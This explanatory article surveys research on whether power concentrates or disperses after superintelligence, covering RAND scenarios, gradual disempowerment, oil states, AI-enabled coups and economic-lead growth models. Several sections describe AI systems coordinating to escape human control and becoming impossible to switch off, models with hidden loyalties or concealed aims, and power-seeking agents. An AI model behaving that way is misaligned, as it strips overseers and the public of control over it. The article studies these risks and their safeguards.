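# Political and economic competition after superintelligence: whether power concentrates or disperses, and what leverage small actors could have

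## What superintelligence, power and leverage mean here

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, but researchers in AI governance and international relations ask who would hold power if somebody did: one country or company, a few rivals, or many people. They also ask what influence a small state, an ordinary firm or an organised group could keep. Since they have no case to observe, they rely on definitions, scenarios, economic models and comparisons with earlier technologies, and their conclusions depend on how sound those methods are.

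Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stage before superintelligence, is AI that can do about all the cognitive work people do. Published definitions differ in how much they require. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, requires a system that can perform any intellectual task humans can. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires a system to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Two people can therefore agree on what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

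AGI might lead to superintelligence quickly. AI systems would help design successors that are better at designing AI, and they could also help design and manufacture better chips. Researchers call this rapid, self-driven progress an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible in the use of AI coding agents to build AI, though they also report sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that many leaders of the top laboratories expect performance to keep rising predictably with model size, data and computing power, in which case superintelligence could be three to five years away. He adds that other researchers doubt this.

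In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and claimed that it opened an "AGI era". International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) put the claim in its headline. Soon afterwards, Rendall and colleagues still described those who think AGI has arrived as "a few". In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Customers cannot download these models and must use them remotely, through the developers or, in some cases, cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Businesses are using such models more, and OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests per business user to its large reasoning models grew 3.5 times between April and November.

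### Four things people call power

An actor can be powerful in one sense and weak in another, and arguments about AI often slide between the senses.

Resources are what an actor can draw on: money, energy, skilled people, weapons, and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI). They are the easiest kind of power to count. Segal puts the US share of the world's AI computing-cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. AGI itself is a resource until someone uses it. According to CNAS, a state that built AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail to turn it into wealth or influence.

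Coercion means making others comply by force or by credible threats of harm. The ability to coerce can lag far behind resources. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the rival unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. If he is right, a state could lead the world in AI by a wide margin and still be unable to force a nuclear-armed rival to do much.

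Governing is harder still, because a government needs people to follow its rules day after day, mostly without being forced. AI could help. Pavel and colleagues imagine authoritarian rulers gaining near-perfect surveillance and the honest advice that their subordinates have always been afraid to give them. But they also imagine states that have AGI losing control anyway, because criminals, companies and political radicals have it too.

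Leverage is the ability to change what a stronger party does by offering or withholding something it values, or by threatening harm. It applies only to a particular party with a particular need, and an actor with very few resources can have it. Suppose a firm of 200 people is the only maker of a $5,000 valve used in the cooling systems of large data centres. If a data centre stops because it lacks a valve, its owner loses $2 million a day, and finding and testing a substitute takes 150 days. An owner with no spares would therefore lose $300 million if the firm refused to ship, and should accept almost any demand that costs less. The firm cannot run the data centre itself and has no other way to pressure the owner.

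The supplier has leverage only during the 150 days it takes to find a substitute. If a superintelligent design system found one in a week, the owner's loss would fall to $14 million. The owner might also stockpile valves, buy the supplier, or persuade a government to seize it. How much a small supplier can extract depends on how soon others can do without it and what they are allowed to do to it, and advanced AI could change both.

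The chip industry is a real example on a larger scale. The United States does not control the semiconductor supply chain alone, so it cannot keep advanced chips from its adversaries unless allies such as Japan and South Korea cooperate, as Pavel and colleagues point out. Those allies hold a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that one or a few actors control and others cannot soon replace. It is unclear how long this chokepoint will last. Two years earlier, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) had written in *AI and Geopolitics* that AI lacked the chokepoints on which nuclear non-proliferation relies, because data and computing power were widely available. If AI became cheaper to build, that description would become more accurate and the allies' consent would be worth less.

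A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 involved several kinds of power. They disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. Segal reads this as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms. Anthropic had leverage because its Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time, while the Pentagon had legal authority and a large budget. Segal concludes that nobody has yet settled whether firms or the state should govern AI.

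### Decisive advantage and the singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, whether or not its holder chooses to use it. Being richer than every rival, or a year ahead in AI, does not qualify unless the lead is also enough to defeat every means of resistance. RAND researchers use a related term, "decisive economic advantage", for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

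If an actor fully used such an advantage, the result would be what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a world democracy or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. States could in principle create one by agreement, without conquest or any side having a decisive advantage.

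The alternative to a singleton is what international relations scholars call anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above the states. Several powers then compete, and none can impose its will on all the rest. Rendall and colleagues describe a decisive advantage gained through superintelligence as a possible move from anarchy to hierarchy. They also cite doubters who think espionage would soon wipe out any lead. When several powers compete, a small actor that one of them mistreats can turn to another, which it could not do under a singleton.

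### Who counts as a small actor

A small actor is a state, firm or organised group that could not win an open contest of resources with the leading powers, though it may still be very large in absolute terms.

Small and middle-sized states have territory, laws and usually armed forces. Middle powers are those that are well behind the United States and China in AI but have an economy, army or industry that others need. Segal lists India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf States, along with the European Union. They hope to lead in part of the AI supply chain, such as energy, chips, data centres or talent, and to gain as much from using AI widely as others gain from inventing it. Segal is not sure they can, and writes that they will never catch up if AI systems learn to improve themselves rapidly.

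Some firms own the systems in question, though they have no territory. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal warns that such companies could cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. A leading laboratory is therefore a small actor relative to its own government but a very large one relative to, say, a country of five million people whose public services depend on the laboratory's model. Specialised suppliers, like the imaginary valve maker, are small actors with narrower leverage.

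Organised groups without territory include trade unions, professional bodies, religious movements, diasporas, activist networks, and criminal and terrorist organisations. Their main asset is usually the ability to get many people to act, or refuse to act, together.

Factions inside a powerful institution are the hardest to see from outside. A few engineers who control access to a model, or a circle of officials around a head of government, may own almost nothing, but their position lets them direct or block the use of what the institution owns. Saying that "the United States" or "the company" has superintelligence therefore leaves open who inside it gives the orders.

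### Three simplified worlds and RAND's eight scenarios

Most arguments about power after superintelligence have one of three worlds in the background.

In the one-leader world, a single state, company or coalition has superintelligence and a lasting lead. Everyone else has to deal with that leader, and has leverage only if the leader still needs something from them. In the few-powers world, two or more actors have systems of comparable strength and compete for allies, suppliers and sites. A small state may therefore have several bidders for what it has, but it may also be caught in a war between them. In the open-access world, almost anyone can obtain superintelligence. Actors would still be unequal, since one with a million chips could run far more copies of a system than one with ten. But no government could count on being better advised or better equipped than the groups it tries to control.

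Pavel and colleagues' eight scenarios differ in how centralised AGI development is, from a single actor or small coalition to a wide spread of developers, and in the outcome for the United States and its adversaries. The table summarises each scenario and shows which simplified world it most resembles. The last column is an interpretation and does not come from RAND.

| RAND scenario | Who develops AGI | What happens | Nearest simplified world |
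|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | The United States and its allies restrict chips and pull ahead of rivals | Starts with few powers, moves towards one leading coalition |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | The United States and China reach rough parity and compete for influence | Few powers |
| The Wild Frontier | Many actors | Open release, theft or cheap training spreads AGI, and states lose control | Open access |
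| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | An accident leads to a treaty, which both great powers evade | Few powers, with development slowed |
| The New '90s | One actor | Washington controls AGI and others trail by more than a year | One leader |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One actor | China gains from rapid adoption while the United States turns inward | One leader |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | AGI systems coordinate and escape human control | None |
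| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One actor leads | China fears permanent decline and risks war | None; a fight to prevent a one-leader world |

Power can become centralised even when development is not. In the coalition scenario, many actors build AGI, but one side pulls ahead by restricting its rivals' access to chips and adopting the technology faster. Power could also disperse after centralised development. A trained model is largely software, so a system that only one company was able to build could spread widely if its owner released it or a thief copied it.

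Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They assumed that AGI is possible and transformative, and they deliberately chose the outcomes with the largest effects over the most likely ones. The scenarios are therefore not forecasts, and the number in each row does not indicate how probable centralisation is. The researchers also mention an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries gain together at everyone else's expense, but they fold it into other scenarios rather than giving it its own. That gap matters for small actors, because this may be the most worrying outcome for most countries.

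### Whom the systems obey

The three worlds, and nearly all arguments about bargaining between their inhabitants, are based on the assumption that the AI systems obey somebody. "The leader" means the person or group whose instructions the systems carry out, so questions about power concern people rather than the AI systems themselves.

The AGI Coup scenario drops this assumption. Hurried companies deploy systems whose goals differ from the intended ones, the systems cooperate with each other, and they become so essential that nobody can switch them off. Pavel and colleagues call the possibility difficult to assess and do not try to explain how the coup would succeed. Rendall and colleagues write that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself become the ruler at the top of the hierarchy.

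Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines mathematically whether such systems would want power. He takes an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, and represents an observer's ignorance of its goals by drawing its utilities at random, favouring no outcome over another. He finds some truth in the claim that such an agent is more likely than not to pursue power, which would mean that power is useful for most goals. But he also proves that in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, so the theory gives no prediction. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. He does not claim that advanced AI will be catastrophic, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train the tendency away. His result suggests that obedience is least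 safe to assume in a one-leader world, where whatever controls the leader's systems controls nearly everything.

People might also give up control by choice. Pavel and colleagues mention that humans could hand authority to AGI for efficiency. By late 2026 people were actively disputing the idea. The newsletter writer thezvi opposes such a handover but, in *AI #197*, expects very strong pressure towards it even if the systems are well behaved.

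If superintelligent systems obey nobody, a superpower and a small state are in much the same position. Leverage over a government works through what its leaders want and fear, such as money, office, reputation and safety, and these may have no effect on machines. The machines would still need electricity, chips and repairs. Any leverage people kept would come from supplying those things, and would end once the machines could supply themselves.

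## How advanced AI could weaken the institutions that divide power

Presidents, generals and company owners need soldiers to follow orders, officials to apply rules, workers to produce things and taxpayers to fund the state, and any of these people can refuse. Courts, elections and unions divide power partly because leaders depend on other people in this way. If AI systems did the same work and obeyed whoever ran the institution, leaders would need these people less, and several researchers argue that most people would then have less influence.

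Their argument has four premises:

1. Rulers and owners need large numbers of people.
2. That need gives the people a hold over them.
3. Advanced AI could do the work and so remove the need.
4. Once the need has gone, the hold weakens, and laws and elections cannot fully make up for the loss.

The evidence comes from economic history, studies of oil-exporting states and reasoning about technology that nobody has built. There is good evidence about how much rulers need people today, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if they stopped needing them.

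### Why rulers depend on the ruled

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. People therefore do most of the economy's work and buy most of what it produces. Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, which most do without being forced, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services.

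The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this reliance pushed states to become more inclusive. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Drago and Laine, argues more bluntly that powerful actors care about ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can remove them from power, by voting or by a credible threat of revolt. Silicon Valley technology companies gave their engineers high salaries and free meals because they needed them to make money.

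Being needed gives people leverage only if they can also refuse, by quitting, striking, emigrating or voting, and if somebody protects their ability to do so. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers but gave them no rights. Some people also have influence without doing paid work, such as pensioners, whose votes governments court.

People might keep the vote even after their work loses its economic value. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, because politicians would rely on AI systems to advise on, write and interpret laws. A government would also lose less by cutting back civil liberties. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying one who stayed. That protection fails if they are replaced by machines that obey the president.

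### When AI does the work

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. AI might do both, and people who lost one kind of work might find no other. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a state that did so would fall behind other states. Employers also pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for AI. People might even stop training for an occupation years before AI can do it, because they expect that it will.

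A simplified example shows how automation could reduce popular influence. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion depends on people going to work. A month-long general strike costs it about $6.7 billion, nearly 7 percent of its annual revenue. Automation then raises revenue to $300 billion, but only $15 billion of it depends on people working. The same strike now costs $1.25 billion, or about 0.4 percent. The government could pay every citizen more than they used to earn and still have much less reason to respond to their demands.

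Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people may live well but no longer steer the economy or the state. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic about the likely outcome. They expect governments to cut spending on schools, because educating citizens would no longer raise tax revenue, and they think competition between states would discourage a generous basic income. The school cuts do not follow from the lost revenue alone, because a government with a vastly larger economy could fund schools from a small fraction of it. The prediction also depends on rulers preferring to keep that fraction.

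People can't simply rely on one institution to correct another, either. If the state taxes AI companies and distributes the money, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as shifting the burden. The companies would also have more money for the kind of lobbying the tobacco industry used for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes.

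The premise that AI will remove the need for people has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while important jobs still required people, those people could become harder to replace and therefore more influential. For example, the magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has 55 percent more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

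That example cannot settle the matter, because demand for workers also rises at first in some models of full automation. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified trajectory, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages grow while AI takes over tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all.

If AI systems obey their owners and commanders, those few people gain the influence that others lose. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that the AI systems themselves could gain it, even if none of them seeks power. Each system could do what it was told while the economy as a whole drifted away from what anyone wanted.

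### Oil states and their exceptions

Rentier states are the closest thing to a test. Their governments get most of their revenue from oil or other natural resources, so they depend less on taxing workers. Countries rich in resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine think one reason is that rulers who get their revenue from oil gain little from educating people. They expect the same of rulers who get their revenue from AI, and call this the "intelligence curse".

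Resource-rich autocracies have differed in how well they provide for their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had long-serving autocrats and resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Under Sultan Qaboos, Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea still had 109 infant deaths per thousand in 2010, and the president's circle monopolised the oil wealth. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that Gulf rulers built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

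Omanis therefore had leverage over their ruler even though he did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that citizens would have the same leverage in a world with advanced AI. A ruler could withdraw the benefits once the danger had passed, and could use AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to find and defeat a revolt more easily.

Norway is the best-known exception. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials and an active press when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

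Norway draws about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo draws about a third from mining, but nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Dependence on resource money can't by itself explain such different results. The quality of a country's institutions before the money arrived seems to be a better predictor. Drago and Laine still suggest watching where governments get their money. In the average OECD country, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in 2022, and Drago and Laine would take a rise in that share towards oil-state levels as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. Such a rise would indicate that governments' incentives had changed, though some governments might resist those incentives.

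Norway is weaker evidence about superintelligence than it first appears. About 70 percent of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, so its government has always depended on its people. Every oil state also employs people to run the wells, protect its rulers and keep the accounts, so none of them shows what would happen to a good democracy whose government could do without nearly everybody.

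Unlike AI, oil runs out, which gives even autocrats a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. But a competitor can make an AI model nearly worthless by training a better or cheaper one, whereas an oil field keeps much of its value whatever other producers do. A government or company can live off AI as a landlord lives off rent only if it can keep such competitors away.

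### Coups that need few supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state quickly, leaving people less time to object than gradual change would. They consider the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try. Established democracies rarely have military coups today because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter has to win over people who may refuse or report the plan, and AI could reduce the number of people needed.

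Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would raise the risk. They list their safeguards together, and the table matches each one to the condition it most directly addresses.

| Condition | Whose cooperation a leader could do without | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems loyal to the head of an institution | Soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order | Rules that AI systems follow the law; several suppliers of military AI; limits on how much of it one person may direct |
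| Hidden loyalties | Colleagues and overseers who would object if they knew | Independent audits of models, training data and code; security that also binds senior executives |
| Exclusive access to powerful capabilities | Strategists, engineers and other experts | Access for several independent bodies; disclosure of capabilities and of how developers use their compute; no single central project unless other risks require it |

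Military AI could be made openly loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. A head of state usually has legal authority over the armed forces, so requiring military AI to obey the head of state can sound reasonable. But those orders may conflict with the law, or courts and ministers may disagree about what the law is. Designers may not decide what the AI should do in such cases, especially if a war or another emergency rushes them.

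Hidden loyalties would bypass public debate about whom AI should obey. A ministry might believe its AI system served the law when the system secretly served one person. Researchers have already built experimental models that conceal their aims, but Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. This would become easier if AI systems replaced the employees who develop AI, because fewer people could notice. Detection methods should also improve, but whether they improve enough depends partly on whether auditors have AI as capable as the developer's and enough access to the system to use it.

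A small group with exclusive access to the most advanced AI could gain an advantage even if the army and civil service do not use AI. Few organisations can afford to build the most advanced systems, and governments may merge those few for security reasons. Within a project, managers may restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a handful of people. This sensibly protects against theft and misuse, but it could give those people better planning and technical advice than the rest of the country combined. Having several leading AI companies makes this less likely, though Davidson and colleagues still see a serious risk from executives and officials within them.

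This reasoning concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025, and there is no case to check it against. It may underestimate how much other people can disrupt a plan, since they can stop paying, block roads or appeal to foreign governments. Its more modest claim about conditions is easier to accept, namely that each role a leader can fill with an obedient machine removes a person who might refuse.

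The safeguards have drawbacks. An AI system that refuses illegal orders has to judge what is illegal, and commanders will be reluctant to depend on weapons that might wrongly refuse in battle. Giving more organisations access to powerful AI makes a coup harder but theft and misuse easier. A leader seizing power could also repeal many of the rules. Davidson and colleagues reply that one person cannot remove some safeguards alone, such as technically enforced contract terms, and that leaders who never see a clear opportunity may never try. They also think leaders have good reason to agree to safeguards early, while none of them knows who would benefit from a coup.

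### Courts and legislatures at ten times the speed

Safeguards like these need legislatures to pass them and courts to enforce them, and both might be too slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI able to substitute for human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate, it imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

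Advanced AI could weaken the institutions that divide power by speeding up technology more than it speeds up the institutions. People would still need to sleep, read and persuade one another, and institutions would still have fixed timetables. During the COVID pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key vaccine meeting almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because the law requires it to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times faster, a two-year court case would span as much technical change as now takes twenty years, and a treaty that took five years to negotiate and ratify would span fifty years' worth.

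AI could speed up some of the work of legislatures and courts by drafting laws, checking evidence or finding terms that all parties could accept. But shortening every delay would do harm, because notice periods, second readings and appeals exist partly to give people time to object.

Slowness also shifts power between branches of government, because a president can sign an order in a day while a legislature needs hearings and votes. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that American policymaking has accumulated so many points where someone can block a decision that unilateral executive action often looks like the solution. People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, but Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no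 concrete federal action on them. They include the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk among worrying examples of government control. If AI produces frequent emergencies, a legislature could lose much of its influence even if nobody attacks it.

### The case for slow change

Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect technology to outpace society in this way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and predict that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. Developers first have to turn better models into products, people have to learn to use those products, and organisations have to change their rules and working methods.

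Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained workers. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

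Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely let them learn from crashes. Armies, courts and tax offices will probably face the same difficulty, and much of what their staff know has never been written down in a form AI could learn from.

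Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing part of human work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, organisations would still need people to do that work, so people would keep their leverage for a long time, and legislatures would have decades to respond. They also disagree with Davidson and colleagues about what AI will be able to do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, they repeat their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Those abilities are close to the political strategy and persuasion that would make exclusive access to advanced AI so dangerous. The prediction does not cover hacking or weapons design.

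Some evidence from 2026 supports Kapoor and Narayanan. The journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal, accepts their account of the labour market. They report that he cites average GDP growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures are evidence against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, because wages could rise for years before they fell.

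Other developments are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. They wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but by 2026 Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages were arguably visible. Businesses are also using AI more intensively, which is the measure Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, judging by OpenAI's count of their requests. This growth does not look like slow adoption, although the count comes from a seller, covers only existing customers, and does not show whether companies have reorganised around AI.

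Thompson disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about AI's dangers. He thinks its capabilities emerge so unpredictably that governments may need to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change. They would strengthen hospitals, power grids and other targets, because they believe that freely available models are only months behind the best ones and that restrictions would therefore delay attackers only briefly. They also admit that American governments have been poor at this kind of preparation.

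An executive or official inside an AI project who had exclusive access to its systems would not need most of the economy to adopt AI, only enough people or machines to carry out a plan to seize power. Slow adoption therefore protects much better against the public losing influence through automation than against a small group that already controls the systems. Even such a group would have to act in the physical world, though, where the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe would slow it too.

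Their essay also does not extend to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually defined. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025 and say they do not know what comes after it. They give good reasons to expect a long transition, but someone who accepts all of those reasons could still believe that people will eventually lose control.

### How long power could stay contested

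Some writers who expect superintelligence within years think the contest for power would be short. AI would change the balance between states so quickly that one might become able to disable the others' armed forces, including their nuclear weapons, with little retaliation. If several states gained that ability at different times, at least one would probably use it. So the contest should soon end with one state in charge, with a lasting balance that several states can enforce, or with humanity losing control to AI.

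The conclusion depends heavily on how likely such an ending is in any given year. At 25 percent a year, the contest has about a 24 percent chance of lasting five years, while at 3 percent it has a better than even chance of lasting twenty. Nobody has a sound way to estimate this probability, and people who expect a quick settlement do so mostly because they assume that superintelligence will soon give someone a decisive advantage.

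A lead in AI might not give a state a decisive advantage if Fearon is right that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces. Rivals might copy the leader's systems, or hold the leader back by threatening to sabotage its data centres. They might also agree to pause development. A state that did gain a decisive advantage might hesitate to use it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, although its arsenal was small then and probably fell well short of giving it a decisive advantage.

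In a long contest between states, one that expected to lose might choose war while it still had a chance of winning, and each emergency would give leaders another reason to put loyal AI systems into the army and the civil service. Even if several superpowers held one another in check for decades, a few people could rule each of them, using AI systems to do the work of soldiers and officials.

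## Whether an early economic lead becomes permanent

A country could end the contest for power without attacking anyone if its economy grew so much faster than the others that they could no longer compete. Historians can show how earlier leads faded, but no economy has yet run on AGI, so the evidence here comes from simple growth models and one large set of simulations.

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether an early economic lead could become permanent. Davidson says he holds his conclusions lightly, and he deliberately ignores the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

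### When bigger economies grow faster

In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and after a century of equal growth it still would be.

Davidson expects growth to become superexponential after AGI, which means that the growth rate itself would keep rising. A country today can spend its income on more machines, but it can't quickly buy more people to work with them. With AGI and capable robots it could buy labour too, use the labour to produce more, and spend the proceeds on still more labour. He represents this with the equation

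Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Under this equation a country's growth rate equals k times its current output, so bigger economies grow faster. The table takes k as 0.01, measures time in years and starts one country at twice the size of the other.

| Year | Output of the larger country | Output of the smaller country | Ratio |
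|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The larger country starts out growing at 2 percent a year and the smaller one at 1 percent. By year 49, the larger country is growing at 100 percent a year and the smaller one at about 2 percent. In year 50 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

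The argument works even if growth never becomes infinite. Suppose the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's. At today's growth of about 3 percent a year, the follower is 14 years behind. If both move along the same accelerating path, the follower stays 14 years behind, but the ratio between their economies grows. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years are seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

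Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much, but he thinks AI labour and physical infrastructure could both double within weeks at the limits of technology. If the economists are right, the rest of his argument matters little, because a lead would stay roughly the same size.

### Trade and the half-of-output threshold

A country's growth depends partly on its trading partners' output, so the equation should apply to trading blocs rather than single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the remaining bloc would be three times its size and would outgrow it. A country or coalition therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

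Davidson thinks the United States could reach that threshold if it led in AI. He bases his estimate on the Industrial Revolution, when Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. The United States already produces a quarter of the world's output, so its share can't grow eightfold. Davidson instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, which would give the United States a little over 70 percent of world output. One country's rise over several centuries is weak evidence for this estimate. Britain also started with only about 1 percent of world output and reached about 8 percent, far below the threshold.

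A coalition could reach a majority of world output sooner than a single country. Davidson roughly estimates that the United States produces 25 percent of world output, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5. Together they have just over half, but they would lose their majority if Australia alone left, so even the smallest member could bargain for good terms in return for staying. That leverage would shrink as the coalition pulled ahead and could keep its majority without every member. Members might also fear that a majority of the coalition would later leave them behind in the same way, though Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together.

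No country makes everything it needs to grow, including advanced chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would do great economic damage. In his example, every country's output falls by two thirds, so a leader that produced more than half of world output still does. Since its economy would soon be doubling quickly, it might accept a short, deep loss in return for lasting dominance. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that let it keep growing faster than the others.

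His example depends on both sides losing the same proportion. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and everyone else 40. If both fall to a third of that, they produce 20 and about 13, and the leader is still ahead. But if the leader relies more on foreign suppliers and falls to a sixth, it produces only 10, less than everyone else's 13. Suppliers whose products are hard to replace could therefore stop a leader from outgrowing the world, at least until it learned to make those products itself.

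### Copying the leader

Davidson finds technological catch-up the most convincing objection. The leader has to invent new technology, while followers can copy it. Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, which helped others build similar systems.

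A leader that wanted to prevent copying would have to stop its companies from selling many of their best products, because foreigners can train models on the answers of an AI system they rent and take apart any robot or chip they buy. Yet these sales would be extremely profitable, because AGI supplies mental work, and most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots with existing German machines. The robots, and the factories that make the next generation of them, would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed to provide the AI, German firms might keep most of the profit.

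A government could forbid this trade, but that would make its own country poorer for a while, and its companies might lose customers to a rival power. In early 2026, Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also described plans to establish American dominance through technology exports. Exports may make other countries dependent on American AI, but they also give those countries better tools and more to copy.

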